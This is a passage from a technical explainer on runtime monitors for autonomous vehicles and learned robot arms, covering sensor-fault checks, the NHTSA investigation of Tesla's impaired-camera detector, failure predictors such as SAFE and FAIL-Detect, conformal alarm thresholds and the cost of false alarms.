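Adding sensors does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) accept that sensor errors are often independent, as when direct sunlight blinds a camera but does not affect the radar, but they describe faults for which this assumption can fail. Vibration can shift a sensor on its mounting, so that its data no longer lines up with data from the others even though each sensor appears healthy. Software can freeze or delay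 the data before the car combines it. A cracked lens can let in moisture, causing distortions that may resemble ordinary clutter in the scene.

Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors to detect shifted mountings, checking time stamps and frame order to detect software faults, and giving each sensor a health indicator to detect damage and dirt. A health indicator can also fail, as regulators say Tesla's detector for impaired cameras did. To help engineers measure such failures, the team released software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data and labels every affected frame. The team has not yet calibrated the severity of these faults against damaged sensors, so a monitor's score on them can't be used as an estimate of its error rate on the road.

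### Implausible changes over time

When only two sensors observe a scene and they disagree, there is no majority to show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which also concerns deliberate deception of sensors, proposes an optional way to break the tie, using a model that predicts the current scene from the previous few moments and the car's own motion. If the camera's data differed greatly from the prediction and the radar's did not, that would be evidence against the camera.

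*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method that follows each detected object from frame to frame and treats a gap in its track as a possible missed detection. Antonante and colleagues cite a rule that applies to an object's class instead. If an object is classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, that probability must stay above 0.6 for the next five frames.

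The researchers added tests of this kind to the Apollo monitor by comparing lists from successive moments, after moving each obstacle by the distance it should have travelled. The overall accuracy of the learned model rose only from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent, but with the best method, the share of reported faults in the obstacle lists that were real rose from around 90 to 97 per cent. To address the gap in the deer scenario, they also suggest having the monitor assume that an obstacle leaving the radar's view probably still exists.

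That would work for the deer because the radar had detected it earlier. It would not work for an object that no sensor has detected, such as a clean pane of glass, because there is no track to be interrupted. A sudden change can also be real rather than a fault, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

### Unfamiliar images

Another warning sign is an input unlike the training data. Engineers call checking for such inputs out-of-distribution detection, and the Collins taxiing system included a check of this kind. Neural networks usually do well on images like those they were trained on and worse on others, but they can still misread a familiar image or read an unfamiliar one correctly.

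*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows with an image classifier that unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong. The classifier was right on 93.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs of animals and vehicles. When the researchers brightened the photographs in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent, with no obvious point at which the images became "unfamiliar". A monitor that rejected everything from the first step onwards would discard about four correct answers at that step for each error it prevented. The classifier also got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong, even though training images are as familiar as any image can be.

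Guérin and colleagues then asked how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. They simulated one by using the known labels, with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. The detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the network's categories, because every answer the network gave about them was wrong. Even then, it missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most trials, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

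Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied that standard to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They compared three monitors:

- The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the approved approach.
- The unfamiliarity monitor rejected images with extreme values of brightness, colour saturation, edge content or entropy, a measure of visual disorder.
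- The internal-activity monitor compared the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

The table gives the results as percentages of all 2,212 simulated test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliarity | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
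| Internal activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The unfamiliarity monitor caught about a fifth of the errors, but it rejected 19.1 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught almost as many errors. The internal-activity monitor was more selective, and about 38 per cent of its rejections were real errors, compared with 21 per cent for the unfamiliarity monitor. The three monitors caught largely different errors, so together they caught nearly half of the total, but they also rejected almost a third of all images unnecessarily.

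Artificially degraded images produced more extreme results. With light random noise, the network was still right on 68 per cent of images, but the unfamiliarity monitor rejected nearly all of them. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. Presumably the noise changed the four measured properties much more than the blur did.

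Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for degraded images because such images are rare in practice. But they conclude that their monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical systems. Their unfamiliarity monitor was deliberately simple. A better one might be more selective, but it would still miss errors on familiar images.

### Rules about what an image shows

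Obstacle lists suit cars, but they omit many conditions that matter to a robot arm, such as whether its gripper is holding a cup. Checking each of these conditions usually requires an additional trained detector, which can also be wrong.

Embedding Temporal Logic avoids the extra detectors. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, start from a pretrained image network that converts each picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures of similar scenes tend to have embeddings that lie close together. An engineer supplies one or more reference pictures of a condition, such as an object that the gripper has not yet grasped. The condition counts as true while

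min d(z, g) ≤ ε

where z is the embedding of the current picture, g ranges over the embeddings of the reference pictures, d is the distance between two embeddings and ε is a threshold. The logic combines such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until", much as signal temporal logic does for measured quantities. A rule could require, for instance, that the gripper keep hold of an object until it reaches a box.

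In the researchers' example, the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped, and the threshold is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three are below the threshold, by less each time, so they satisfy the rule. In the fourth frame the gripper has grasped the object, and the distance breaks the rule by exceeding the threshold by about 0.02.

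The team set the threshold in two ways, one that balanced missed detections against false alarms and one that used statistical calibration to reduce missed detections. They tested both on a simulated car that had to reach a goal. Calibration raised the share of true events that the monitor recognized from 83 to 93 per cent, but lowered the share of its reports that were correct from 87 to 79 per cent.

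For the robot arms, the researchers scored each monitor with F1, which combines those two shares and reaches 1 only when a monitor makes neither kind of error. Across three simulated tasks, the new method averaged 0.817. Two existing methods, which measure how much a picture differs from those of successful runs, averaged 0.790 and 0.751. At stacking blocks, the new method scored highest, with 0.897 against 0.852 for the better existing method. At sorting blocks, no method scored above 0.6. At picking up and placing an object, one of the existing methods scored 0.992 against the new method's 0.961, so rules about specific conditions do not always beat a general measure of unfamiliarity.

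The team also tested the method on five recorded episodes from DROID, a collection of real robot-arm demonstrations. The method scored 0.813 at recognizing the phases of each task, while Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390. Qwen2-VL dates from 2024 and the team tested a small version, so the gap is weak evidence of what current models could do.

The method also put the phases in the right order in four of the five episodes. In the fifth, the phases had similar embeddings, which Kapoor and colleagues list among the method's main limitations. A rule of this kind can use only the differences that the image network preserves, so no threshold will separate a clean pane of glass from an open path if their embeddings are nearly the same.

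## Tesla's detector for impaired cameras

Tesla runs a perception monitor in customers' cars as part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The monitor, called a degradation detection system, is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and then warn the driver, who is the fallback.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating FSD crashes in such conditions since October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the first four, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and it upgraded its preliminary evaluation (PE24031) to an engineering analysis (EA26002). The analysis covers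 about 3.2 million vehicles, according to the document that opened it, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

The alleged defect also changed. In 2024 the agency suspected that FSD's "engineering controls" failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026 the alleged defect was the detector's failure to recognise that the cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. The investigation excludes conditions that a car can overcome with its own equipment, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights.

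### Cameras without radar

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA, the company developed the detector as part of that change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

The change meant that the cars could no longer check their cameras against radar. They can still compare one camera with another, but a fog bank impairs every camera that faces it. The detector therefore has to judge mainly from the images themselves whether they are good enough to drive by. This is hard when haze makes an empty road look much like a road with a grey car on it.

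NHTSA wants to know how well Tesla understood this problem. Tesla had given the agency a document titled "Radar Saves Us". In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA said the document appeared "particularly relevant" to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind the document. The title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers had measured or concluded.

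### What the detector did before the crashes

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or the car did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In these, too, the detector missed the impairment or left the driver too little time to react, and each time FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

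If FSD is still tracking the vehicle ahead, it can brake even when the detector has missed the fog. The dangerous case is when the fog also hides the vehicle, because only the driver can then prevent a collision, and the driver has had no warning.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. Tesla's own analysis suggested that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though that does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA is concerned about the updated detector as well as the original. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it was about to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

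Tesla has also said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the degradation that glare causes, according to NHTSA's summary closing the preliminary evaluation, which cites an April 2025 earnings call. The agency has since asked which cars have the capability and whether it would have helped in each crash. Tesla's claim is only about glare. Fog and dust scatter or block light before it reaches the camera, so better processing of the light that does arrive may recover much less, even if the capability works as Tesla described.

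We can't calculate the detector's rate of missed detections from nine crashes, because a list of crashes would omit drivers who took over after a timely alert. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla for counts of correct alerts, false alarms and missed detections for two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It has also asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the updates' training and test data contained. Those figures could reveal a gap in the training, but they would not show how early a driver gets a warning.

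### How many metres a warning is worth

A detector that raised an alert one second before every crash would miss none but would be almost useless. The missing measure is warning time, the interval between the alert and the collision that will follow if the car continues unchanged.

Warning time depends on everything that happens before the alert. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, and for each level of severity, the NHTSA letter requests four intervals:

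1. from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
2. from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
3. from first detection until the driver receives an alert
4. from the alert until the system disengages.

The agency also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before or as the system disengages, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

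Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) towards a vehicle that has stopped in fog. Assume that the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond to an alert (a figure chosen for this example, not taken from the investigation) and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 75 metres before the brakes take effect and another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres while stopping, so the alert must come at least 150 metres, or five seconds at the initial speed, before the stopped vehicle. The table shows what happens when the alert comes later.

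| Warning time | Distance left at the alert | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 108 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 97 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 68 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | the car just stops |

Most of the benefit comes in the last two seconds. A three-second warning sounds useful, but the driver spends nearly all of it reacting. (If the vehicle ahead were moving at 20 metres per second instead of standing still, the same driver would need about 3.3 seconds.)

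Suppose the fog bank comes into view 450 metres, or 15 seconds, before the stopped vehicle. Recognising the fog and alerting the driver can take at most ten seconds in total if the car is to stop in time. If they take 12, the car hits the vehicle at 97 kilometres an hour, even though the detector correctly identified the fog.

The detector also has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle is visible. If visibility in the fog is 100 metres, a stopped vehicle becomes visible 50 metres too late for this driver, however good the cameras are. Most fog banks do not have a stopped vehicle in them, so many correct alerts will seem unnecessary to drivers.

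False alerts annoy drivers, which may tempt a maker to make alerts less intrusive. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and what testing Tesla did to see whether drivers could recognise the alert and respond. A driver who is looking away from the screen may take longer to notice a quieter alert, and at 108 km/h the car travels 30 metres every second. The agency has also asked about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including whether they increased missed detections.

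A human backup, unlike the F-16's automatic one, needs time to notice the alert, understand it and brake. The car could give the driver more time by slowing down automatically at the first sign of fog. At 15 metres per second, the driver in the example would need only about 56 metres to react and stop. The taxiing aircraft's "slow" command worked on the same principle.

### Crashes that are hard to find

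Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it was examining. It has not said how many crashes might be missing, and there may be none. In a separate inquiry into late crash reports, Tesla said that a data-collection problem, since fixed, had affected their timing (NHTSA, 2025).

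When a detector misses glare, it doesn't log the glare. A company that searches its logs for crashes with a "degraded" entry will therefore find only those in which the detector worked, even if at the last second. To find the crashes in which it failed completely, someone has to watch the video, read a police report or listen to the driver.

NHTSA has broadened its definition of a relevant crash. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency mentioned reduced visibility that the car had detected or that consumers had alleged. The July 2026 definition also includes conditions identified in assessments after the incident.

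Which crashes the search finds also depends on how recently FSD must have been engaged. The 2024 request covered crashes in which FSD was active within the last 30 seconds, and the 2026 request shortened this to 15. Tesla uses five seconds in its public safety statistics, according to a letter from two senators published by Senator Markey's office (2026). If a driver saw trouble and took over six seconds before impact, the crash would fall within both of the agency's time limits but outside Tesla's. The senators, who are critical of Tesla, also point out that the company acknowledges that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication systems may affect its ability to capture some events.

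### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla holds that FSD assists a driver who remains responsible throughout. In an April 2024 briefing, which NHTSA summarised in an email the following month, the company emphasised that it tells drivers the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant and in full control. On this view, a driver who sees fog ahead should take over without waiting for an alert. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since fog and low sun are often as obvious to a person as to a camera.

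It is weaker if drivers do not know where FSD's limits lie. The agency wrote in 2024 that drivers might not realise they were responsible for choosing where and in what conditions to use FSD. In 2026 it wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. It also asked Tesla whether a series of public statements was accurate. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". These posts do not show what any of the nine drivers believed, but they make it harder to argue that drivers should have known when to stop trusting the system.

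The public has seen little of Tesla's technical case. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first set of answers confidential permanently, saying competitors could use them to improve their own technology. Public knowledge of the crashes therefore comes largely from the agency's summaries.

The open investigation does not establish that the detector is defective. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those for the details of each crash and the material behind "Radar Saves Us". The four intervals were still due in August. By early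 December there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or a decision to close the case.

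## Predicting when a learned robot arm is about to fail

Tesla's detector is meant to catch one problem, an impaired camera. But a robot arm can fail even with a perfect view of its workspace, for example by closing its gripper a centimetre short of a cup or letting the cup slip on the way to the shelf. Researchers have therefore built detectors designed to predict task failure, whatever the cause.

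Many research robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector of the same name, reports that such models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. Nobody can train a separate detector for every instruction a user might type, so the detector also has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

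### Reading the policy's internal state

SAFE is a small network that predicts failure from the policy's internal data. At each step, the policy's last layer produces a long list of numbers, which the policy then converts into a motion. In plots of these lists for one policy in simulation, those from failing runs clustered in the same region whatever the task. SAFE turns each list into a failure score in less than a millisecond. It learns from successful and failed runs, and nobody has to mark when a failed run went wrong.

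The team tested the detector on three models in simulation and on one of them with a real Franka arm. The real arm attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth, and the team collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. They left three randomly chosen tasks out of the detector's training. They scored the detector by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. A detector that guessed at random would score 50 per cent.

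In simulation, the version that did best on withheld tasks averaged 81 per cent on familiar tasks and 78 on withheld ones. On the real arm it scored 87 and 64, still better than the strongest alternative, which compared the policy's internal state with stored examples and scored 80 and 60. The plots for the real arm showed no clear failure region, perhaps because its tasks and failures were more varied.

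To measure warning time, people watched the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised its alarm earlier than that. In one simulated benchmark, it detected 40 per cent of the failures after the first time step. That leaves plenty of time to intervene, but the arm has hardly moved by then, so the detector is probably responding to a difficult starting scene rather than a mistake. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

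### Learning only from successful runs

Collecting thirty failures per task is easy when the robot is unfolding a cloth, but not when it is carrying glassware or touching people. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which needs only successful runs. Its most consistent version trains a network to convert the robot's observations from those runs (camera features and joint positions) into random noise of a standard size. An observation unlike the training data tends to produce a larger output, and the size of that output is the failure score. Because the score measures how unfamiliar an observation is, it can miss a failure that looks like a successful run.

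The policies in these tests were each trained for one task and were not vision-language-action models. Four tasks ran in simulation, including placing a nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. On real hardware, two arms folded a red towel or cleaned up a spill.

Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. It averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on hardware. Those averages use the best of several scoring methods in each setting, so a user who had to pick one method in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The alarms usually came before a successful run would have finished, but they may not have come before the failure. Xu and colleagues also found that the scores sometimes depended mostly on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and little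 on the images.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Someone still has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. Both teams used conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Finish training the detector, then run the policy again and keep the successful runs.
2. Record the highest failure score that each of these runs reached.
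3. Sort the scores and choose one near the top as the threshold.
4. In service, raise an alarm when a run's score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose nine successful runs had these highest scores:

0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.35, 0.44

If the engineers can accept false alarms in 20 per cent of successful runs, they set the threshold at 0.35, the second-highest score. If a tenth successful run resembles the other nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. That score exceeds 0.35 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 10 chance.

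In general, with n successful runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a 10 per cent limit, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.44. For a 5 per cent limit, k is 10, but there is no tenth score, so the engineers need more runs, at least 19 in total. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 runs for each task and took the highest of the 19 scores as the threshold.

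SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during the run. Xu and colleagues split the successful runs into two groups. They use one group to calculate the average score at each moment and the other to decide how far above that average a score may rise before it triggers an alarm. A score that is normal while the gripper closes can then set one off while the arm is still approaching.

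*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the 5 per cent limit on false alarms is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. A particular set can give a higher rate. With 19 runs, there is a 13.5 per cent chance (0.9¹⁹) that none of them scores as high as the top tenth of successful runs. About one in seven robots calibrated this way would have a false-alarm rate above 10 per cent.

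The method also does not limit missed detections. Even a useless detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy the same bound on false alarms.

### When new runs stop resembling the old ones

The argument about the ten places in the ranking assumes exchangeability, which means that the new run's score arises in the same way as the old ones and is equally likely to take any place. Suppose someone moves the arm next to a window, and the different light adds 0.15 to every score without making the robot worse at its task. The nine runs in the example would score between 0.27 and 0.59, and six of them would exceed the threshold of 0.35, raising the false-alarm rate from 20 per cent to about 67. If the light lowered the scores instead, there would be fewer false alarms but probably more missed failures.

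Xu and colleagues changed the objects in two tasks on real arms. In one, they crumpled the red towel and put a blue spatula beside it. In the other, they used a green towel, although the training data had only white and grey ones. With thresholds set under the original conditions, most scoring methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some justification. Setting new thresholds from successful runs under the changed conditions helped, but the robot must first work unprotected in those conditions to supply the runs. In simulation, however, the original thresholds still worked well after the team raised a camera by ten centimetres partway through a run.

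*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that engineers must refit a detector that reads a policy's internal features for each new policy, because different networks produce different feature values for the same scene. A maker who retrains an arm's policy every month therefore needs a record of which version each detector was fitted to, and new runs to recalibrate it. In a Simplex system, by contrast, the safety case for the backup remains valid after any change to the main controller. Monitors that watch the robot from outside, for instance by asking a general vision-language model whether the arm will finish in time, don't need to be refitted for each policy.

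New tasks are the hardest case, and handling them is the reason for using a general policy. SAFE's thresholds were set on familiar tasks, and on new ones its false-alarm rate exceeded the target in three of five benchmarks. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built a similar detector and aimed for false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. On tasks the detector had not seen, the rate was 26.5 per cent. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by changing the runs used to train SAFE and set its threshold.

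### Raising the alarm before the failure

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including those long after the failure occurs, so it may learn to recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLA-TuG, a detector that also reads the policy's internal state but learns from each failed run only up to the point where the failure begins. A Gemini model marked that point from video. The training and test runs came from two recent policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones.

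The table compares it with a version of SAFE. Each score is the percentage of failures caught at or before the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. A detector that flagged runs at random would score at most 20.

| What was new in the unseen tasks | SAFE: familiar / unseen | VLA-TuG: familiar / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The task (simulated) | 65 / 40 | 68 / 40 |
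| The combination of skill and objects (simulated) | 65 / 41 | 67 / 47 |
| The skill itself (simulated) | 63 / 30 | 68 / 39 |
| The task (real arm) | 45 / 25 | 48 / 26 |

VLA-TuG's advantage is largest for an entirely new skill. On the real arm, though, neither detector does much better than chance at giving early warning on a new task.

Podolinsky and colleagues also replaced ordinary conformal prediction with a method that limits false alarms and late or missed detections together, and gives no threshold if it cannot support both limits. It gave no threshold in four to seven of 14 repetitions of the simulated experiment, depending on the limit. When it gave one, the false-alarm limit held on new tasks in 40 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with at most 21 per cent for the older methods. The limits were loose, at 15 to 50 per cent, but when the method gives no threshold, engineers at least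 learn before deployment that the detector is not good enough.

None of these scores explains why an alarm went off. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a detector that breaks the policy's internal state into features that correspond to recognisable facts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". If "gripper about to close" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND can report that the policy is closing the gripper too early. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. The typical alarm came ten steps after the failure began, so MIND detects failures quickly more than it predicts them.

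MIND did much worse on a real arm. Its main version had a ROC-AUC of 70 per cent when the task was putting a pot and lid on a stove and 60 per cent when it was stacking cups, and with so few attempts neither result is clearly better than guessing. The best version caught 8 of 11 stove failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. Ahmed and colleagues point out that only 9 to 14 per cent of the recorded frames showed a failure, because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. Stopping that quickly protects the equipment but leaves little failure data for training the detector. MIND's written diagnoses were also unreliable, naming the right type of failure in 15 of 48 simulated cases with one policy.

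*CheckVLA* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. It caught 70.4 per cent of 186 failures in time, with an average lead of 10.6 steps.

A clock, which is much simpler than a world model, can also detect failures with high accuracy, without any sensors. Many test runs stop as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed ones continue until a time limit, so a run that is still going late on is probably a failure. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) put a clock through the same procedure as FIPER, a published detector that combines measures of how unfamiliar the images are and how uncertain the next action is. The clock's balanced accuracy matched or beat FIPER's on four of five tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block, where the clock scored 97 per cent and FIPER scored 71.

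In a controlled test with 816 new simulated runs, the clock scored 50 per cent when every run lasted equally long and 96.5 per cent when runs stopped at success, with nothing else changed. The clock's alarms come late, and it never clearly beat FIPER on a measure that penalises lateness. But Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that visual monitors give useful warning before a failure begins. In their own test on two simulated tasks, adding visual information to the robot's state and actions raised ROC-AUC by 0.35 percentage points, well below the two points they had set in advance as a useful gain.

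This criticism applies less to SAFE. In the simulated benchmark with early stopping, its developers cut all runs of each task to the same length, and on the real arm they let successful and failed runs last equally long. Li and colleagues did not retest SAFE's trained detector. MIND also responded faster than a rule based only on elapsed time. That rule, which raised an alarm once a run had outlasted 95 per cent of successful ones, responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND.

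### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot arm fails in 20 of 1,000 runs. This rate is realistic, since a simulated arm tested by Xu and colleagues succeeded in putting a can in a bin in 98 per cent of 1,000 runs. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the failures raises 18 correct alarms. If it also flags 10 per cent of the 980 successful runs, it raises 98 false alarms, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct.

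Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are real = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of runs that fail, T is the share of failures caught and F is the false-alarm rate. The table applies it to the same detector with different failure rates.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
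|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The bottom row has the same share of failed runs as SAFE's tests on the real arm, where half the runs failed. In such a test, nine in ten alarms would be real, compared with only about one in six for a policy that rarely fails. The same detector's alarms are therefore less likely to be real when the policy is better, and an operator who has already checked the arm for several false alarms may respond more slowly to the next one.

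If 20 runs in 1,000 fail and at least half of the alarms must be real, the detector can flag at most 18 of the 980 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent. Conformal prediction needs at least 54 successful runs to support a limit that low, even if conditions don't change.

### What an alarm is worth

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth using if a failure does much more harm than a stop. Suppose the arm is carrying glasses, each stop takes a minute, and clearing up a broken glass takes ten. Responding to all 116 alarms takes 116 minutes. If stopping saves the glass at all 18 real alarms, it avoids 180 minutes of clearing up. If it saves only half of them, it avoids 90 minutes, and the owner would do better to switch the detector off.

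Whether a response works depends partly on how late it comes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this in simulation by returning failed runs to earlier moments and trying different responses from each. Of 66 failures by one policy, 14 had a moment from which the robot could probably still succeed by carrying on. With a scripted response, in which the arm paused, put down anything it held and backed away before trying again, 33 had such a moment. The last such moment typically came at step 64 of 220, but a monitor that counted the steps since the arm last made progress sounded its alarm, on average, at step 133.

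They also calculated how many false alarms a user could afford if each alarm made the robot stop, reset the scene and start again. They assumed that a reset cost ten times as much as the time taken by a typical successful run. A failed run then wasted the equivalent of about 0.23 resets, while a false alarm cost about 1.25, and there were 6.3 successful runs for every failure. The break-even false-alarm rate, even for a detector that recognised every failure instantly, was therefore about

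0.23 / (6.3 × 1.25) = 0.029, or 3 per cent.

The progress monitor missed some failures and detected others late, so its break-even false-alarm rate was only 1 per cent, and its actual rate was 7 per cent. On the two strongest policies, no detector was clearly better than leaving the robot alone. The SAFE-style detector saved money in three of six evaluations on weaker policies, as expected given that those policies fail more often. All the failures in this study were timeouts in which nothing broke and nobody was hurt. If a failure can injure someone, many more false alarms are worth tolerating, provided the robot's response to an alarm is safe.

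Interventions can also turn successes into failures. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a model called Astra supervised a robot policy from Xiaomi. In 11 scenes the policy succeeded alone but failed under supervision, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In one case, apparently after a false alert that the robot had stalled, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn. Astra rescued more than half of the runs that failed because of the order or progress of the steps, but only 2 of 10 execution failures on tasks the policy had never completed alone. *RoboRecover* (2026) had better results. Adding a monitor improved two recovery methods, and the robot succeeded in 77 per cent of tests when an alarm made it return to an earlier state.

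Stopping is riskier when the arm is holding a glass of water. An abrupt stop spills the water, and opening the gripper drops the glass. In a fixed-arm experiment described in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), allowing for the liquid's motion lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees. If the hand is moving at half a metre per second and slows evenly, it travels another 22 centimetres during the stop. A detector that reads the policy's internal state gets new data only when the policy runs, which was every 0.4 seconds in VLA-TuG's simulated tests, so the hand may travel 20 centimetres more before the alarm. In that case, an obstacle 30 centimetres away is too close for a gentle stop, and the robot must either spill the water or hit the obstacle.

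*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid could make an emergency stop from its current position without falling or hitting something. The same idea would suit an arm carrying a full glass. The arm could slow down when a gentle stop was about to become impossible, without waiting for a failure alarm.

Asking a person for help avoids some bad automatic responses, but people have limited attention. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, which sets its thresholds according to how often a supervisor can respond. Ten people used it to supervise simulated robots while playing a memory game, and both the robots and the people did better than with the next-best methods. The robot needs a safe way to wait if the person may not answer in time.

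Waiting is hardest when the robot is holding a person's arm, for example to guide it into a sleeve. Locking the motors may trap the person in a painful position, and letting the motors go limp may drop the arm. A sensible response might be to stop pulling, support the arm's weight and let the person move away. The right choice depends on the forces and on which way the joint can bend, and a single failure score includes neither. An explicit force limit, checked before every command reaches the motors, would protect the person even when the detector misses the failure.

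## Checking a robot's plans and motions before they are carried out

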